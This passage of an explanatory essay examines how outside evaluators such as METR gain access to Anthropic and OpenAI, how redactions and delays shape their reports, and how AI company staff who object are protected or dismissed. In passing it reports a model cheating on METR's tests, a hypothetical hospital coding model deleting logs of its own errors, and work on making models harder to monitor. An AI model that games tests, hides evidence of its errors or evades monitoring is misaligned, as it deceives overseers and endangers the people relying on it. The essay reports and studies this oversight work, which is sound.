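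A week later, METR, which had worked with Anthropic for more than a year, published a review under terms that are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's answer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so perhaps Anthropic was describing its practice and not its contracts. But an unused right can still influence what people write, as with the vetoes in drug-trial protocols.

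Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October, after those reviewers had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can require cuts within categories of sensitive information defined in advance. Fixed categories are an improvement, since they presumably don't allow Anthropic to cut a passage just because it is embarrassing, but Anthropic still decides whether a disputed passage falls into one of them.

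Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could study this information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they assess. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

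OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may not want to if it hopes to be invited back. A limit on the length of delays, like Project Zero's 90 days, would make these requests much less worrying.

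| Arrangement | Access | Could the company block the report? | Redaction | Delay | Telling readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to questions | Yes, where conclusions depended on non-public information | Yes | Possible by withholding approval | METR disclosed the review |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models and data at four companies | No, but a company could leave silently | A company's own non-public information | One week's notice of the draft | Only for cuts METR judged highly relevant |
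| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Yes | Any part | Possible by withholding approval | METR stated that there were none |
| Anthropic's terms of 15 October 2026 | Similar to that of its own risk assessors | No | Set categories, which Anthropic applies | No general limit announced | METR may disclose cuts and whether its findings depended on them |
| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | An agreed scope for each assessor | No | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI says evaluators may disclose large cuts |

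Most entries in the last column describe terms that allow an evaluator to tell readers about cuts but don't require it. METR usually does tell them, but an evaluator more anxious to please could accept the same terms and say nothing.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's largest study under close access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR published the study on 5 November, one week after the access period ended.

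METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The study started two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

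METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Someone who saw only these numbers could reasonably think very little had changed. METR had other reasons for its estimate of about two, but it could not show readers all of them.

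METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell roughly where the gaps are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow the acceleration of AI R&D. This gap is especially unfortunate because a government deciding how urgently to act would want to read that analysis first.

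Anthropic told METR that the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the cuts left outsiders less able to check METR's work, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up too. This reason holds up fairly well because it would also apply to a welcome result. A method for speeding up research is useful to competitors whether it pleases or alarms readers. The reason may also be a good one for anyone who fears a race between AI companies. But a source told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge the risk, and in this case the two overlapped almost completely.

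### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same investigation produced the clearest example of a difference between the public and private versions. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in its private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

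METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

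The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how sure Anthropic was. Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for the missing admission, which describes no method a competitor could use and is now public. Anthropic may simply have trusted its central estimate and wanted a short sentence. Its motive is also harder to guess here than with the deleted logs, because a company preparing to sell shares might be happy for investors to hear that its research had doubled in speed. Readers learned about the doubt on 5 November, 113 days after the date to which the assessment of those models applied.

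### When METR thinks a cut is fair

In its Sol report, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check an outside report for sensitive technical details that the evaluator might disclose accidentally. Companies will show an evaluator more if they know that the details will stay private. METR accepts that a reviewer may remove a number that reveals how a company trains its models, but not that a reviewer may change METR's conclusions about the danger. Sato also considered review reasonable for the GPT-5 report, partly because METR had not intended that report as formal oversight. This implies a stricter standard for reports that governments and the public are meant to rely on.

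A hospital could act on an evaluator's conclusion about the deleted logs without seeing the transcripts, but a conclusion is less useful on its own when experts disagree about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had anticipated the problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that people were talking about auditing AI companies before there were many standards to audit them against. Accountants check a company's books against public rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute.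 Two competent evaluators could therefore read the same private file and reach different conclusions, and the public would have no way to choose between them. An evaluator that publishes only its conclusion is giving readers a useful expert opinion rather than an audit.

### Evaluators who need to be let back in

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. So the company cooperated on every listed report about an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

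In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR and METR has too few staff for the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

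METR's published work is the best evidence against Gyges's objection. METR publicly said that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and that "less than two" should have been "roughly two". A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish all of that. But Gyges's objection also concerns reports METR might decide not to write and requests it might not make, which can't be assessed from what it has published. METR's own admission about unflattering claims suggests that the pressure is real, even if its effect so far has been small.

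Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Mowshowitz endorsed a quicker remedy, that Congress should subpoena what Anthropic knows, including METR's full report. A subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and legislators could read the evidence without publishing it. It would help only with questions they already knew to ask.

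Legal powers would not remove the need for employees willing to explain what the data mean. METR's fifteen interviews at Anthropic depended on such employees. At OpenAI, one of the researchers who dealt with METR lost his job in October, and he and the company disagree about why.

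## What happens to staff who object through official channels

Suppose the researcher who found the deleted logs objects to her company's decision to hold the result until launch. She could leak it, or resign and talk about it, but companies ask staff to raise concerns through a formal channel provided by the company or the law. That is usually the better choice, because a formal complaint can correct a mistake without revealing attack methods or trade secrets. But it will only get the finding out in time if someone with the power to publish it has to answer her before launch.

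### Who has to answer, and by when

Staff who object would normally start with their manager, who may be the person who delayed the paper. Above the manager, the routes differ between companies. OpenAI's process for misalignment incidents lets employees appeal to senior leadership, but it does not cover ordinary research papers. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The board route matters because the officer also approves the company's Risk Reports.

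Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations. The committee can now also delay a launch, which gives it leverage over managers who want to release a model, but much less over managers who only want to withhold a paper.

The table includes the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 has required of large AI developers since January 2026.

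| Channel | Who has to answer | By when | Power to release a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager | No general deadline | Usually only to send it on for review |
| Anonymous channel under SB 53 | The company | Monthly updates | None of its own |
| Safety committee | Depends on the company's rules | No general deadline | It may hold up a model, which is a different power |
| Board | Directors, who see SB 53 complaints at least quarterly | No deadline for a decision | Yes, by instructing management |
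| California's attorney general | Nobody in particular | None in SB 53 | Can sue, and a lawsuit may bring documents out |
| Authorities under the EU's whistleblower directive | The authority | Seven days to acknowledge, normally three months to give feedback | Mostly limited to obtaining documents for its own use |

Only the board clearly has the power to publish, and it has no deadline for doing so. At the invented company, the launch is five weeks away. If the researcher uses the anonymous channel after a week, her first monthly update could arrive two days after the launch, and she might learn only that the investigation is continuing. The directors might not see her complaint for another two months.

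### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In early December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its products. He reported it internally, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model.

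By his account, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter taken down immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted the letter. He said he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the next month but never received them.

Both companies disputed the finding. OpenAI said it had investigated his report as soon as it arrived and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own products. It added that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI, and that it had encouraged him to use internal channels so it could test his concerns before he made them public.

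Jones waited 13 days before going public, a short time compared with the 90 days that Project Zero gave vendors. The lawyers had a good reason to want the letter deleted if it would have helped people get round the filters. Their case was weaker if it only told people that a flaw existed, which would make it closer to Project Zero's early notices. A written explanation would have let Jones remove whatever was dangerous and repost the rest.

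In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. In March he sent a broader complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, produced violent and sexualised pictures from harmless requests, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it or change its age rating. Within days of a CNBC report on his letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had objected to. The company said it was continually adjusting its controls.

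The new blocks support Jones's March complaint, but they don't settle whether his December technique worked. They came after three months of internal reports and about two days of press attention. If his account is right, lawyers silenced his warning, but he still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back such shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most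 former employees from their promises.

The threat probably mattered even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee deciding whether to talk to a journalist in 2023 could not have known that the company would back down.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks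 after other channels had failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. Someone who loses a fair argument about a 3% figure may sincerely believe that the channel has failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo complained about something closer to publication delay. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His account matches those Brundage and Cunningham gave when they left, although all three had lost some sympathy for the company.

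OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and California now forbids contracts that stop staff from making protected disclosures. OpenAI's exit agreements are therefore mostly in the past. At Google DeepMind, older contracts still forbade criticism in late 2026.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

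Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to her objections.

The short gap between objection and dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because raising objections is part of a safety researcher's job. If a researcher raises a serious concern about once a month, almost any dismissal, fair or unfair, will come within a few weeks of one. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI treated people who broke the same rule differently depending on whether they had objected.

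### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was.

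A week later, on 8 October, the three published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni each gave a different reason for the dismissal in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and accompanying posts.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
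|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face inquiry | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Ran alignment tests; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
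| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI told him the reason only verbally, without saying what he had written or when, and that a guard then walked him out of the building. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. If Korbak remembers the meeting correctly, OpenAI gave him a different explanation from the one it gave Fortune, though a manager might have mentioned only the latest of several problems.

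OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also shared a memo from 7 October, the day before the letter appeared, in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

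The three also denied a rumour that they had given The Information the material for a September article about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such techniques. They said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them another rumour, about a shared memo to the board. Balesni called the official reason a pretext and said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

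Much of this depends on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says that its staff broke "clear policies". The three write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". This disagreement is unusually easy to settle because a written policy has a date. OpenAI could publish the rules on talking to outside evaluators that applied in August without revealing anything the researchers had said to METR. Wang's account is also easy to check, since a request to an IT department normally leaves a record. Balesni's statement that he discussed his work with board members and senior executives is easy to check too.

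OpenAI has fair reasons for saying little in public. Former employees have some claim to privacy, describing a leak can disclose the same information again, and a detailed accusation may lead to a defamation suit. None of these reasons would stop OpenAI from giving Korbak the details in writing.

OpenAI may also have been right about one of the three and wrong about another, since opening an executive's email and talking too freely to an evaluator are quite different kinds of conduct. The dismissal of three safety researchers in the same week could simply have resulted from one investigation into leaks, or managers could have gone looking for violations by people they already distrusted.

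Nothing on the public record establishes that OpenAI withheld a particular safety finding by firing the employees. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor both came out before the dismissals. Any harm to disclosure would more likely come later, if colleagues who know of a problem decide it is safer not to tell outsiders.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid making models any harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with all three requests. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors, which is good evidence against that specific fear. The agreement cannot show whether OpenAI's staff now talk to METR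 as openly as Korbak did.

### How far staff trust the channels

Four or five disputed cases are too few to show how often objections succeed, and cases where a manager releases a paper after a complaint don't make the news. A survey could help, but there are few good surveys of AI company staff on this subject.

For a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, across five continents. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even fairly powerful ones often could not resolve their concerns. Most did not work at AI labs, so the findings give only some idea of what happens there. The study is also a better guide to how objections fail than to how often they fail, because people with no concerns had little reason to take part.

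Recruitment could badly distort a survey inside the labs as well. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them distrust its hotline. A whistleblower support group advertises a survey, and half of the distrustful employees answer it but only 5% of the others do. The group receives 95 replies, 50 of them from distrustful employees, and reports that 53% of staff distrust the hotline when the true figure is 10%. The company's own survey may instead understate distrust, since employees who distrust the hotline may also doubt the survey's promise of anonymity and not answer.

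Petition signatures are a cruder sign of whether employees expect to be punished for speaking up. The three researchers write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition for slower AI development, and NPR puts the total across the leading companies at more than a thousand. So in July 2026, many people at OpenAI did not expect to be punished for signing a general statement alongside hundreds of others. An employee who alone raises an unwelcome result about a product on sale is much more exposed to punishment.

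The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. It noted that OpenAI had done so after press reports about its exit agreements. Without a published policy, outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed its own rules, though publishing one does not prove that the channel works, as the later dispute at OpenAI shows.

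### What California law protects

SB 53 is the first American law to specifically protect AI safety staff. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". That probably includes the hypothetical researcher, but probably not the press officer who watched colleagues soften the researcher's paper. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition far too narrow, since such incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*).

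LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that anyone employed under California law is protected when reporting a violation of the act, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI finds it unclear who counts as covered, so a researcher may have to guess whether she is covered before deciding whether to report such a risk.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to the text on CounselStack, she may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The text does not list journalists, customers or outside evaluators.

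In the OpenAI case, that omission means this part of the law would not protect Korbak if he told METR about a catastrophic risk, even though OpenAI had appointed him to deal with METR. It might protect Balesni's statements to senior executives, if the subject was serious enough.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires a large developer to run a channel through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Each quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that companies may not adopt policies or contracts that prevent protected disclosures.

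An employee who sues has to show that her disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This test is similar to asking, as in the comparison with a welcome result, whether the company would have fired someone who was equally careless with confidential information in order to spread good news. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

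### Whether a softened paper would count

Most of the delays described in earlier sections are not obvious crimes. The table applies SB 53 to some of them, assuming a covered employee reports each one to the attorney general and honestly believes what she reports.

| What the company does | Would SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| Launches a new model and publishes the required report two weeks later | Yes, because the delay breaks the act |
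| Holds a paper on deleted logs for six months | Probably not, since the act sets no deadline for papers and the harm is too small |
| Changes "3% of runs" to "uncommon" in a system card | Probably not, unless this materially misleads readers about a catastrophic risk |
| States that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon when its tests suggest otherwise | Very likely, because the act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
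| Delays telling anyone that an internal model can break into hospital networks | Perhaps, if she can point to a specific and substantial danger |

The act therefore gives little protection to the researcher with the deleted logs. An older California law may protect her better, because it covers employees who report any suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. If the company advertises that its coding model keeps complete records, she could reasonably suspect deceptive advertising. The state's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on that kind of mismatch between a company's assurances and what it knew. If the company says nothing about the model's records, even the older law may not help her.

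### Europe and Congress

European protection is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer penalizes a worker after a report, it must prove that it acted for another reason.

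The directive also protects a worker who goes public, including to the press, if she has reported to an authority and received no appropriate response in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. This comes close to what the Right to Warn signatories asked for, but it relies on a three-month deadline rather than the employee's own judgement that other routes have failed. The directive still covers only reports about breaches of certain EU laws, and delaying a research paper rarely breaches them. It is also doubtful how much it would help someone employed in San Francisco.

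The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their case within 180 days, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

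Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require a risk of 50 deaths, so it would cover more findings. If a hospital's model deletes evidence of its own errors, a court might well see a danger to public health, but lawyers could dispute whether the danger is "substantial" when the rate is 3%.

### One company judging two questions

AI companies need confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets, dangerous details, and models, which cannot be recalled once stolen. An employee who shares such material may sincerely but wrongly believe it is harmless. If a company could never fire anyone who had recently raised a concern, careless or dishonest employees could protect themselves by raising one.

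The company decides both whether the employee broke the rule and whether the objection had merit. It also wrote the rule, holds the evidence, and may gain if the objection goes away. The bodies that Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to all belong to OpenAI. The board committee is independent enough to stop a launch, but the three were asking it to defend a culture. They had also already lost their jobs and their access to the files.

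A vague rule about sharing information outside the company makes selective enforcement easier. Safety researchers routinely talk to people at other companies and at groups like METR, and many of these conversations are useful because they are informal. If the rule is strict and everyone breaks it a little, managers can enforce it against whomever they choose, much as Gebru's colleagues said Google did with its two-week notice period. A company could rebut that suspicion by reporting how many people broke the rule in the past year, what each person shared, and what happened to them.

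### Proposed remedies and what they would cost

The easiest remedy is to write down the rules for working with outside organisations, as the three researchers asked and OpenAI agreed to do in principle. The rules could list the approved contacts and the kinds of detail that need permission, and name someone who must answer requests within two days. The danger is that a cautious legal department will write rules that are clear but too strict. Requiring approval for every message to METR, for example, would badly slow an investigation.

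An appeal to people outside the employee's chain of command would address the conflict of interest more directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a process for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which is reviewed by a three-person panel that includes one member from a list the employee proposes. The employee can appeal the outcome and ask the agency to make the record public.

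An AI company could copy most of this. If it received 20 such objections a year and each took three panel members five days, the reviews would take 300 working days, or a little more than one full-time job, which is not much for a company with thousands of employees. Launch delays would be a bigger problem, because a stubborn objector could hold up a safe model. A limit of ten working days per case would keep these delays manageable.

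To affect publication, the panel would also need some power to order it, which almost nobody in the first table has. It could be limited to ordering the company to publish one sentence giving the 3% figure, rather than a whole paper. Most companies would resist even this, since a panel might misjudge what a competitor could infer from the sentence. The board could keep the right to overrule the panel, provided it recorded its reason.

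Legislators could add approved outside evaluators to the list of people staff may tell. An employee could then take a finding to someone with the expertise to understand it, which an attorney general's office sometimes lacks. But more people would hold dangerous information, and each would be another target for spies. An evaluator that depends on the company for access might also be reluctant to act on what it hears.

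Some people favour paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and has received many tips as a result. This would work poorly under SB 53, because even 30% of the law's maximum fine of $1 million would be only $300,000, compared with the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose. Larger fines would raise the reward, but would also give companies' lawyers one more reason to keep findings out of writing.
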